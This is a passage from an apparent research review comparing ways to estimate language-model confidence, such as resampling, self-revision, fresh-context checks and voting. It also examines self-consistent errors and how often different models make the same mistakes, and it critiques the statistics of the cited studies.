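However, the judge's errors may not have been random. It was given the whole chain of reasoning when it estimated the starting belief, although it was instructed to use only the steps up to each point. If the conclusion influenced that estimate, the slope would be too high. For example, if the estimated starting belief included a tenth of each change, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfectly rational reasoner would have a slope of about 0.02. Two human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they did the same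 task and could have made the same error. Giving the judge only the text up to each step would avoid the problem.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence became steadily better calibrated in most cases as they reasoned, while ordinary models showed no such trend. If reasoning entrenched beliefs, the reasoning models should have become more overconfident instead. The researchers interrupted models after each tenth of their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. They used trivia questions, on which accuracy changed little between the beginning and the end.

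Exploring alternatives seems to matter more for calibration than explicitly thinking about confidence. Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning and asked it for its confidence again. Removing the passages that explored alternatives or backtracked raised calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning at all. Removing the passage where the model assessed its confidence raised the error only to 0.06. Adding the word "Wait" to make models continue reasoning did not reliably help.

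The same study found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. But its tables give identical results for two reasoning models, which suggests a copying error, so the exact count may be wrong.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and calibration error grew. On questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, more effort raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

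When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence. The last result therefore means the models became more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This would be less worrying if confidence in right answers rose even more, because right and wrong answers would then be easier to tell apart.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, reasoning improved calibration when it produced a better answer or a plausible alternative. Neither found that longer reasoning was enough by itself. If a question requires only recall and the model hasn't learned the answer, longer reasoning will uncover little, and the extra text may only make the model's answer look better supported.

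Newer models also give mixed results. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. Confidence after solving was often better calibrated and ranked answers better. But for Claude on logic problems, calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. An overseer could not fix these scores by rescaling alone, because AUROC also fell.

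Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that such failures occur because a model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens and then generates text to support it. Their data do not support the claim that calibration gets worse beyond a certain length of reasoning. On 47 trick questions, a small Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every level. These results cannot both be right, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

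### What makes a revision informative?

Asking a model to criticize its own answer is usually not enough to improve its confidence estimates. Zong and colleagues asked four models to reconsider their answers and confidence up to five times, showing them all earlier rounds. Accuracy did not noticeably improve. Calibration and AUROC got worse on factual questions and slightly better on mathematics. Given the same prompts, a Llama model became less confident over the rounds and a Qwen model became more confident, on both factual and mathematical questions. These changes in confidence seem to depend more on the model than on the quality of its answers.

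Having a fresh copy of the model critique the answer works better in some cases. Mei and colleagues showed a new instance the first instance's reasoning and asked it how likely the answer was to be right, without letting it change the answer. Asking neutrally slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking the new instance to look for flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened calibration for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly doubled the share of its answers with a confidence of 90–95%.

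These improvements could have occurred without the critics finding actual mistakes. The models started out overconfident, so a prompt that lowered every confidence score by the same amount would also have reduced calibration error. The study did not report AUROC, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

Training can teach a model when doubt is justified. To develop their CritiCal method, Zong and colleagues collected a model's answers and stated confidence on 2,000 questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution and wrote a critique of the confidence, and the researchers then trained the model to produce these critiques. The table compares stated confidence with no critique, after one round of self-critique, and after this training. StrategyQA requires combining several facts, and MATH-Perturb contains altered mathematics problems. Both models in the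 table have 7 billion parameters.

| Model and test | ECE: none | ECE: self-critique | ECE: trained | AUROC: none | AUROC: self-critique | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, StrategyQA | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek distilled, StrategyQA | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MATH-Perturb | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

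Training improved both measures in all three cases, while self-critique improved neither. But on the mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's stated confidence still tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, since its AUROC stayed below 0.5. On questions that needed only one fact, training made almost no difference, probably because there was little reasoning to criticize. The method depends on reference solutions, so the new information came from outside the model. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The DeepSeek model's calibration on MATH-Perturb improved about as much after training on StrategyQA as after training on mathematics.

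Other methods train the confidence itself. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again afterward. The first should match how often the model solves the question over a group of attempts, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. The difference between them then shows what the model learned about its answer by reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of calibration training before reinforcement learning. The improvement in calibration persisted across a range of reasoning lengths on AIME 2026 problems.

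Outside feedback can make a single revision informative without any training. Suppose a model writes a program that has a 60% chance of being correct, and a set of tests passes all correct programs and one in ten faulty ones. If the program passes, it has a 94% chance of being correct, and if it fails, it is certainly faulty. The test results are evidence because they depend on whether the program is correct. An objection from a user who has not checked the answer is not evidence of this kind, but the experiments with fictitious advisers suggest that it could still sharply lower the model's confidence or make it change a right answer.

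## Which works better when the two are compared, and does combining them help?

Most published comparisons of independent resampling and sequential self-revision measure only accuracy, but a procedure can produce more right answers without producing a better confidence score. Suppose revision raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but the model then states 95% confidence in every answer. An overseer can't tell from those scores which answers are right. Ten fresh samples might leave accuracy at 60% and still show which answers need checking.

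### Confidence from fresh contexts and from one conversation

Vo and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of confidence scores when they asked each question 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in one conversation. They scored one of the model's fresh answers in two ways, by the share of fresh replies that matched it and by the share of replies in the conversation that did. For each score, they accepted the answer if the share reached a threshold and rejected it otherwise. They counted a decision as correct if it accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

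The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over three standard tests: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions). The last two columns use the B-score, which combines the two shares.

| Model | Fresh contexts | One conversation | Stated confidence | B-score | Fresh contexts, then B-score |
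|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 78.4 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| Command R+ | 78.7 | 74.5 | 55.3 | 65.1 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 77.8 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 |

The share in fresh contexts did better than the share in one conversation for all four models, but only because of Humanity's Last Exam, where it was ahead by 4.5 to 19.7 points. On the other two tests, each score did better in four of the eight comparisons, and their averages were almost equal (82.2% and 82.5%).

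The choice of thresholds makes the result less certain. Vo and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the most correct decisions and describe no separate set of questions for testing it, which makes every score look better than it is. They also used one threshold per model and score for all three tests. For GPT-4o, the thresholds were 100% in fresh contexts and 65% in one conversation. The 65% threshold suited the two easier tests but probably let through many wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 54.3% of its decisions were correct. AUROC would have been a cleaner test because it needs no threshold.

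The B-score of an answer a is the difference between the two shares:

B(a) = P(a in fresh contexts) − P(a in one conversation)

The B-score is how often a model gives an answer in independent samples minus how often it gives that answer when its earlier answers are in the context. When GPT-4o is asked for a random digit, its most common pick is 7, which has a B-score of about 0.6 because the model picks it far less often when its earlier picks are in the context. An answer that reflects knowledge should stay common in both settings, while a habitual guess should become rarer. The B-score therefore serves as a second check, and an answer that passed the first rule is rejected if its score is too high.

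Adding this second check improved the rule based on the share in fresh contexts by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, and did not improve the rule based on the share in one conversation. Even the small gain is doubtful, because a second threshold tuned on the same answers will rarely appear to make results worse. The check improved stated confidence, a much weaker rule, by 5.2 to 18.3 points. The B-score was also weak by itself, probably because it is the difference between the two shares and doesn't show how high either share is. An answer with a share of 20% in both settings has the same B-score as one with a share of 100% in both.

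On 27 questions that Vo and colleagues wrote, the order reversed, and the share in one conversation did better for seven of eight models. This is mostly due to how they scored requests for a random choice, which made up a third of the questions. Such a request has no right answer, so they counted accepting a digit as correct only if the model gave it no more often in fresh contexts than chance would predict. GPT-4o's 7 should therefore have been rejected, and a rule that accepts answers because they are common in fresh contexts is bound to get this wrong. When the random choices are left out and the results for easy and hard factual questions are averaged, each score does better for four models.

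The experiment therefore gives modest support for using fresh contexts, but it tested only models from 2024 that answered without long reasoning. It compared fresh contexts with asking the question repeatedly, but not with asking the model to revise its answer.

### Accuracy at equal budgets

There is more research on accuracy. Snell and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using equal amounts of computation, mainly on mathematics. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* credits them with showing that extra computation, used well, can make a small model perform as well as a far larger one on problems the small model already sometimes solves. Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether resampling or revision works better with a fixed amount of computation.

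Sharma and Chopra (2025) report the most one-sided result in favor of revision in *The Sequential Edge*. They gave five open models problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. In the parallel condition, a model wrote three, six or nine separate replies of up to 4,096 tokens each, and a vote decided the answer. In the sequential condition, the model took the same number of steps with the same token limit, but at each step it continued from its earlier reasoning and looked for errors in it. The sequential condition won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six separate replies.

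Much of this advantage probably comes from the token limit. Suppose a problem takes 6,000 tokens to solve. None of six separate replies can finish within 4,096 tokens, but a sequential chain with the same total budget can spend it on one long solution and finish in its second step. Sharma and Chopra also excluded replies without a valid answer from the vote, so a reply that reached the limit before answering contributed nothing.

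Their own results fit this explanation. Sequential steps led by an average of 18.6 points on the two AIME sets, which need long solutions, and by 4.5 points on GPQA. With separate replies, Qwen3-235B did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-30B in five of six comparisons on AIME, though it was clearly better on GPQA. With sequential steps on AIME, the larger model trailed after three steps and led after six, as one would expect if it writes longer solutions and needs more room to finish them. In a further test, sequential steps stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead at total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. But that test used only Qwen3-30B on GPQA, and even the largest budget leaves little room for each reply when it is divided among several.

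The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2024 after six sequential steps is 66.7% in one table and at most 56.7% in another. The lower figure would make that comparison a tie.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, removed the limit on reasoning and found the opposite. They tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. Voting over fresh solutions beat taking the last answer in a chain of up to eight revisions. In programming, where tests chose among the fresh solutions, resampling also beat revision, even when the revising model received error messages from the tests. On AIME, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its previous response.

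Gu and colleagues then tested three possible causes:

- **Voting.** Fresh solutions might win only because a vote combines them. Voting over the answers in a chain did not raise its accuracy on AIME. In programming, choosing the best solution in the chain narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Long contexts.** Earlier solutions make the prompt longer, which might distract the model. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on single solutions almost unchanged (62.2% without it and 63.2% with it).
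- **Too little exploration.** Models reasoned much less when they could see earlier solutions. In chains that showed all of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens on average in programming. Successive solutions were also more alike than fresh ones.

They concluded that the lack of exploration was a main cause. The comparison is somewhat unfair to revision, though, because it matched the number of solutions rather than tokens. Shorter reasoning meant that the chains used fewer tokens, but it also made them less accurate.

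The lack of exploration matters even more for confidence than for accuracy. In one chain, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two successive rounds with nearly the same text, when the right answer was 735. A score based on stability would count the second answer as confirmation, although the model had hardly reworked the problem.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* reports a third comparison, in which both methods were capped at four times the token allowance of a single answer. The model either wrote three answers in parallel and chose one, or wrote one answer, critiqued it and revised it once if necessary. On 60 difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt, 48 with revision and 52 with parallel answers. Qwen3-Next-80B solved 31, 30 and 30, in the same order. The parallel method used more of its allowance and, with DeepSeek, cost almost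 twice as much per problem as revision ($0.176 against $0.096). Each method was run only once on the 60 problems, so DeepSeek's four-problem difference between the methods is at most weak evidence that parallel answers work better.

Revision did worst on tasks in which a model operates apps. A review after every two steps lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%, while comparing several plans before carrying one out gave a rate of about 51%. Actions in an app can have lasting effects, so a bad change of plan may be harder to undo than a bad edit to a written answer.

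Rance and colleagues make the best case for revision. They argue that fresh samples help little on problems a model seldom solves, because each further problem solved can require exponentially more samples. For example, revision solved some AIME problems after 128 fresh samples had failed. But revision does not always work better on hard problems. Gu and colleagues found that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage of fresh programs was largest on the hardest programming problems.

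These studies suggest that fresh samples are usually a better use of a budget than revision, if the budget allows each sample to finish. Sharma and Chopra's result is better evidence for letting a model reason at length than for asking it to revise.

### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute than resampling or self-revision. In one exchange from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a model estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it gave 2%. Asked for five with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five estimates look like one judgment with a range added around it, but a single example cannot show that this is typical.

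Jhang tested the format on problems with exact answers. Some required updating a probability on new evidence, and others combining the success rates of two groups, which the prompt stated either as successes or as failures. The table shows the average error for four models, in percentage points. The last row is the difference between a model's answers to the positive and negative versions of the same problem, which should be zero.

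| | One estimate | Step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a probability | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining two rates | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Several estimates worked worse than one for updating a probability, but far better for combining rates. Also asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points.

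When Jhang took the replies with weights and averaged their estimates equally instead, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so the weighted averaging was not the problem. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates the models wrote, though the experiment does not show how. Step-by-step arithmetic was best on all three measures, so on problems like these, extra text is more useful for working out the answer than for listing alternatives.

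The sample was small, with 12 updating scenarios and eight pairs of wordings, and the four models were not among the strongest available. Jhang also tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, in a larger set of experiments, where the effect of asking for five weighted estimates varied by model. In one experiment, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet's by 4.2.

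The spread of estimates in one reply is still not a substitute for the spread of fresh samples, because a model may generate its later estimates to make the list look reasonable.

### Checking an answer in a fresh context

An overseer can keep the checking step of self-revision but run it outside the original conversation. The overseer opens a fresh context containing the question and the proposed answer, asks the model whether the answer is correct, and uses its probability for "True" as the confidence score. This may reduce choice-supportive bias, provided the prompt does not present the answer as the model's own.

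*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested such a check on five small models and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). It compared the check with two scores based on the model's probabilities for the answer options, one of which is divided by option length. The table gives AUROC, using the plainer of the two prompts for the check.

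| Model and test | Fresh check | Option probability | Option probability, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.494 | 0.578 | 0.614 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.503 | 0.562 |

The check was excellent for Qwen on science questions, but on questions about misconceptions, a score that needs no extra call did better. TinyLlama's check was worse than guessing and tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Changing the prompt's wording moved a smaller Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. One plausible reason for the difference between the science and misconception results is that a model can detect an error in reasoning but will accept a falsehood it would also have produced itself, though the two tests differ in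 several other ways.

Phalod did not compare the check with agreement among fresh samples. Ding made that comparison with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for the agreement rate, 0.21 for stated confidence averaged over ten ratings, and 0.19 for a true-or-false check. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence did better than agreement on a second measure, the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all possible cutoffs (0.30 against 0.44). A much larger test by Farquhar and colleagues provides better evidence for agreement, though it used older models. In that test, semantic entropy ranked answers better than a true-or-false check.

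Agreement among samples does not always work better than self-reported confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet on trivia questions, while self-reported confidence reached 0.920 and 0.959. The exact figures mean little because the two models gave only nine and eight wrong answers, and agreement among three samples can take only a few values. Adding agreement to self-reported confidence brought no reliable gain in that paper, but Del and colleagues found a clear gain in reasoning models.

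### Judging an answer against its rivals

A check can also include other answers the model has produced. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, drew four samples per question and tried several ways of scoring them. In one, the model saw all the candidates and picked the best, and its probability for that choice was the confidence score. In another, it judged separately whether each candidate was acceptable.

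Having a model pick the best candidate is a good way to choose an answer but a poor way to measure confidence, because the probability of its choice only measures how that answer compares with the other candidates. If all four candidates are wrong and one is less absurd than the others, the model may choose it with a probability of 95%. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.51, little better than guessing, while judging each candidate separately gave 0.65.

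A "None of the above" option lets the model reject every candidate. Adding this option and treating a high probability for it as doubt raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and left accuracy almost unchanged. No method was best throughout, however. GPT-4.1 did best on TruthfulQA when it judged a single answer without seeing alternatives (0.71), while the small Ministral 3B did best on medical questions with a method that combined comparing answers, judging them separately and including "None of the above" (0.74). These scores are not strictly comparable because the methods chose different answers and so had different mistakes to detect.

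Kapikiran and colleagues removed duplicate candidates before the model judged them, so four samples with the same answer became one candidate. This discarded the information that the agreement rate uses. Telling the model how often each answer occurred, or keeping the count as a separate score, might work better, but the comparison did not include either option.

A judge may also add little to a vote when the aim is only to choose an answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, five models each wrote three answers to mathematics problems. Letting the same model choose among its answers gave 186 right answers out of 292, while a vote gave 182 and cost 12–21% less. In programming, choosing the program that passed the largest number of public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model chose. Some of the model's failures were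 technical, and keeping the first program whenever the model returned no usable choice would have recovered 61 of them, but choosing by test results would still have given more correct submissions.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out another problem with judging such scores. When AUROC is calculated over a whole set of questions, a score can do well by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Separating easy questions from hard ones helps an overseer decide which to send to an expert, but weighting votes requires telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Among answers to the same question, several existing scores often had an AUROC close to 0.5 on harder combinations of model and test.

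### Revising independent samples before a vote

The most direct way to combine the two methods is to draw independent samples, have the model revise each one separately, and then take a vote. The answers do not influence each other, and the model can still correct mistakes in each one.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that decides when to stop revising. The model revises a sample without randomness, using only the question and the latest solution. If the revision reproduces the solution exactly, another attempt would do the same, so the method keeps that answer as a vote and uses the remaining computation on a new sample. The unchanged solution may still be wrong, but this procedure can't revise it further.

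With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and equal computation, the combined method matched a plain majority vote on three of five sets of mathematics problems. On the other two, the plain vote was better by up to 7.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, both methods reached 84.6%, while revising only the original four samples reached 81.5%. Revision raised the accuracy of individual samples by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and 49% of first revisions changed nothing. The combined method was faster, with a median of 78.5 seconds per question on a subset of MATH500, compared with 176.5 for the plain vote.

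The drawback of revision is greater for a confidence score than these accuracy figures indicate. The combined method collected about one sixth as many votes, which makes the standard error of the agreement rate about 2.4 times as large. With 24 votes and a true share of 60%, the standard error is 0.10. With four votes, it is 0.24, so the agreement rate gives little information about any single question.

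Revision could nevertheless make each vote more informative. Take two questions with two options each. Samples are right 90% of the time on the first and 30% on the second, so agreement is 90% on the first and 70% on the second, where the common answer is wrong. If one revision keeps 95% of right answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones, the shares of right samples become

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875

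0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.425

The vote is still wrong on the second question, but agreement there has fallen to 57.5%, compared with 87.5% on the first. The gap has grown from 20 to 30 points, which makes the wrong answer easier to spot. This only works if revision helps on questions the model tends to get wrong. If revision kept 80% of right answers to the second question and repaired 5% of wrong ones, the share of right samples would fall to 27.5%, and agreement on the wrong answer would rise to 72.5%.

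### Tests that are still missing

No published study seems to have directly compared the agreement rate with a confidence score from requested revision. Such a study would score one answer from a current reasoning model in two ways. The first score would be the share of fresh samples that match the answer. The second would come from prompting the model to revise the answer several times and recording whether it keeps the answer and what confidence it reports. Both scores have to refer to the original answer. Otherwise, a procedure that corrects the easy mistakes would be left with harder ones to detect and might look worse for that reason alone. The two procedures should also use the same number of tokens, enough for every sample to finish, and any thresholds should be set on separate questions.

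It is also unknown whether agreement among the same samples ranks answers better after revision than before. Bilal and colleagues report accuracy, but experiments like theirs already produce the answers needed to calculate both agreement rates. Checks in a fresh context need a similar comparison, on current models, with using the same number of tokens to draw more samples.

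## What happens when every sample makes the same mistake?

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the agreement rate is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if it gave the same correct answer every time. Drawing more samples only repeats the mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, measures how common they are, and tests which methods can detect them.

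### How common are self-consistent errors?

Tan and colleagues took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, and an inconsistent error if any of the samples differed.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. All 15 samples would be wrong only 3.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would give the wrong answer 94% of the time, and all 15 samples would be wrong 40% of the time. So at a higher temperature, some self-consistent errors would show up as disagreement among the samples.

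In tests of nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA (trivia), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A larger model's unanimous answers can be more reliable than a smaller model's, even if unanimous errors make up most of the larger model's mistakes. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gives 500 unanimous answers, 100 of them wrong. A larger model gives 800 unanimous answers, also with 100 wrong. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 20% to 12.5%.

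Different prompts often lead to the same errors. In Ding's experiment, participants wrote their own prompts, and an average of 2.5 participants asked each question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right) for every participant who asked. A few of these cases may be due to flaws in the questions, some of which looked ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

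### Which methods can detect them?

For each combination of four models and two question sets, Tan and colleagues built one test with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent errors. Both tests had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations. The probe is a small neural network trained on labeled examples to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether its answer is right. The probe figures come from testing each probe on the question set it was not trained on.

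| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| True-or-false check | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, plus a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fell from 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors to 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. This is almost automatic, because the researchers selected the errors for having no disagreement. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, no right answer can have a lower entropy. At best, it can tie. If a share t of the right answers are also unanimous, then

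AUROC = t / 2

which can never exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers were unanimous. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible if the ten samples used for the entropy differ from the 15 that defined the errors.

The low figure therefore describes only the errors that disagreement cannot reveal. If both tests use the same right answers, semantic entropy's AUROC for all errors is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each type of error is. This gives about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors are self-consistent, and 0.67 if half are.

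The drop in the other methods' scores is more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't involve those methods. We should still expect some of the drop for token probability, since an answer that a model always repeats must have a high probability. But a probe can use any pattern in the model's internal activity, and its score also fell, from 0.89 to 0.75. In these models' internal activity, self-consistent errors resemble right answers more than other errors do, though not exactly.

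Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of this. If the official answer is wrong and the model is right, the model will probably repeat its answer every time, and no detector should flag it. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their correctness labels with human judgments and found one disagreement, but this check could miss errors in the official answers if the human also relied on them.

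### Can a better voting rule help?

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more sophisticated vote could find the truth when the most common answer is wrong. They asked five open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers. They drew 25 samples for each question at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0, and compared five rules:

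- take the most common answer;
- take the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer to be;
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule, which comes from research on human crowds, selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 92% will. The rule selects "no", the correct answer, because 20% of people chose it when only 8% were expected to. This may happen because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people get it wrong.

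No rule consistently did better than a single sample. The table compares the accuracy of a single sample with that of a majority vote over 25 samples, at temperature 1.

| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% → 61% | 27% → 29% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 80% | 10% → 12% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% → 80% | 12% → 9% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 77% | 28% → 25% | 50% → 50% |
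| Qwen3-235B | 70% → 70% | 21% → 20% | 52% → 52% |

On a fourth set, Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense, a majority vote scored 23 to 24 points lower than a single sample for three of the four models tested. This is hard to believe. A gap that large is only possible if many samples are right on most of the questions where the majority is wrong, so the majority answer should often change when the questions are asked again. But it changed in only 1.5% of cases between the two temperatures. The drops may instead come from how the researchers counted the replies.

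Across all four sets, changing the temperature altered the leading answer in 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that temperature doesn't make samples independent. But a vote over 25 samples is stable even when the samples vary a lot. If each sample has a 30% chance of giving the less common of two answers, two of these votes differ only 3.4% of the time.

### How far does this result reach?

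The study's broader claim is that polling a model cannot improve its truthfulness unless something outside the model checks the answers, but the experiments support only a narrower claim.

The questions had only two possible answers, so wrong votes on a question could not be split among different answers. In that respect, such questions are the worst case for voting, though the researchers consider them the best case. The basic prompt also told the models to answer with just one word, so those that did not reason before answering had little chance to reach an answer in different ways.

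The choice of questions matters too. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave 80% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam kept questions that leading models had failed, so low accuracy was likely and opposing the models was bound to look good. However, the five models came out after the exam, so their accuracy of 10% to 28%, on questions where guessing would give 50%, does suggest that they share errors with the models used to select the questions. On the forecasts, each model was close to chance, so the models had little or no knowledge for a vote to combine.

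The study could also have missed a modest benefit. It used 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 from each of the other sets, and the uncertainty on BoolQ was about ±8 points. The 6-point gain for GPT-OSS-20B may be due to chance.

In mathematics, a plain vote among samples improves accuracy without any outside check. Wang and colleagues showed this in their original experiment with PaLM, and newer models still benefit. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors a single sample made on MATH-500, for models with and without extended reasoning. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of sampling in mathematics to checkers that filter out wrong answers, but checkers cannot explain these gains because plain voting doesn't use them.

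Their finding that confidence does not correct a mistaken vote has better support. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as token probability and length, on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Do other models make the same mistakes?

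A second model is a useful check if its errors differ from the first model's. Estimates of how often this happens seem to conflict, mainly because they measure different things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. The questions came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at competition problems from the MATH dataset that several of their models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started with the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and counted how often Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error.

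| Study | Cases considered | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM leaderboard | Both models are wrong | 60% (33% by chance) |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face leaderboard | Both models are wrong | 42% (13% by chance) |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, MATH | Several models are wrong | 53% |
| Tan and colleagues | One model makes a self-consistent error | 9.6%, in every sample |

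The figure for MATH is striking because most of its problems have many possible wrong answers, so models would rarely agree on one by chance. The last figure is lowest partly because it includes questions that the second model gets right. The chance that model B repeats a mistake by model A is

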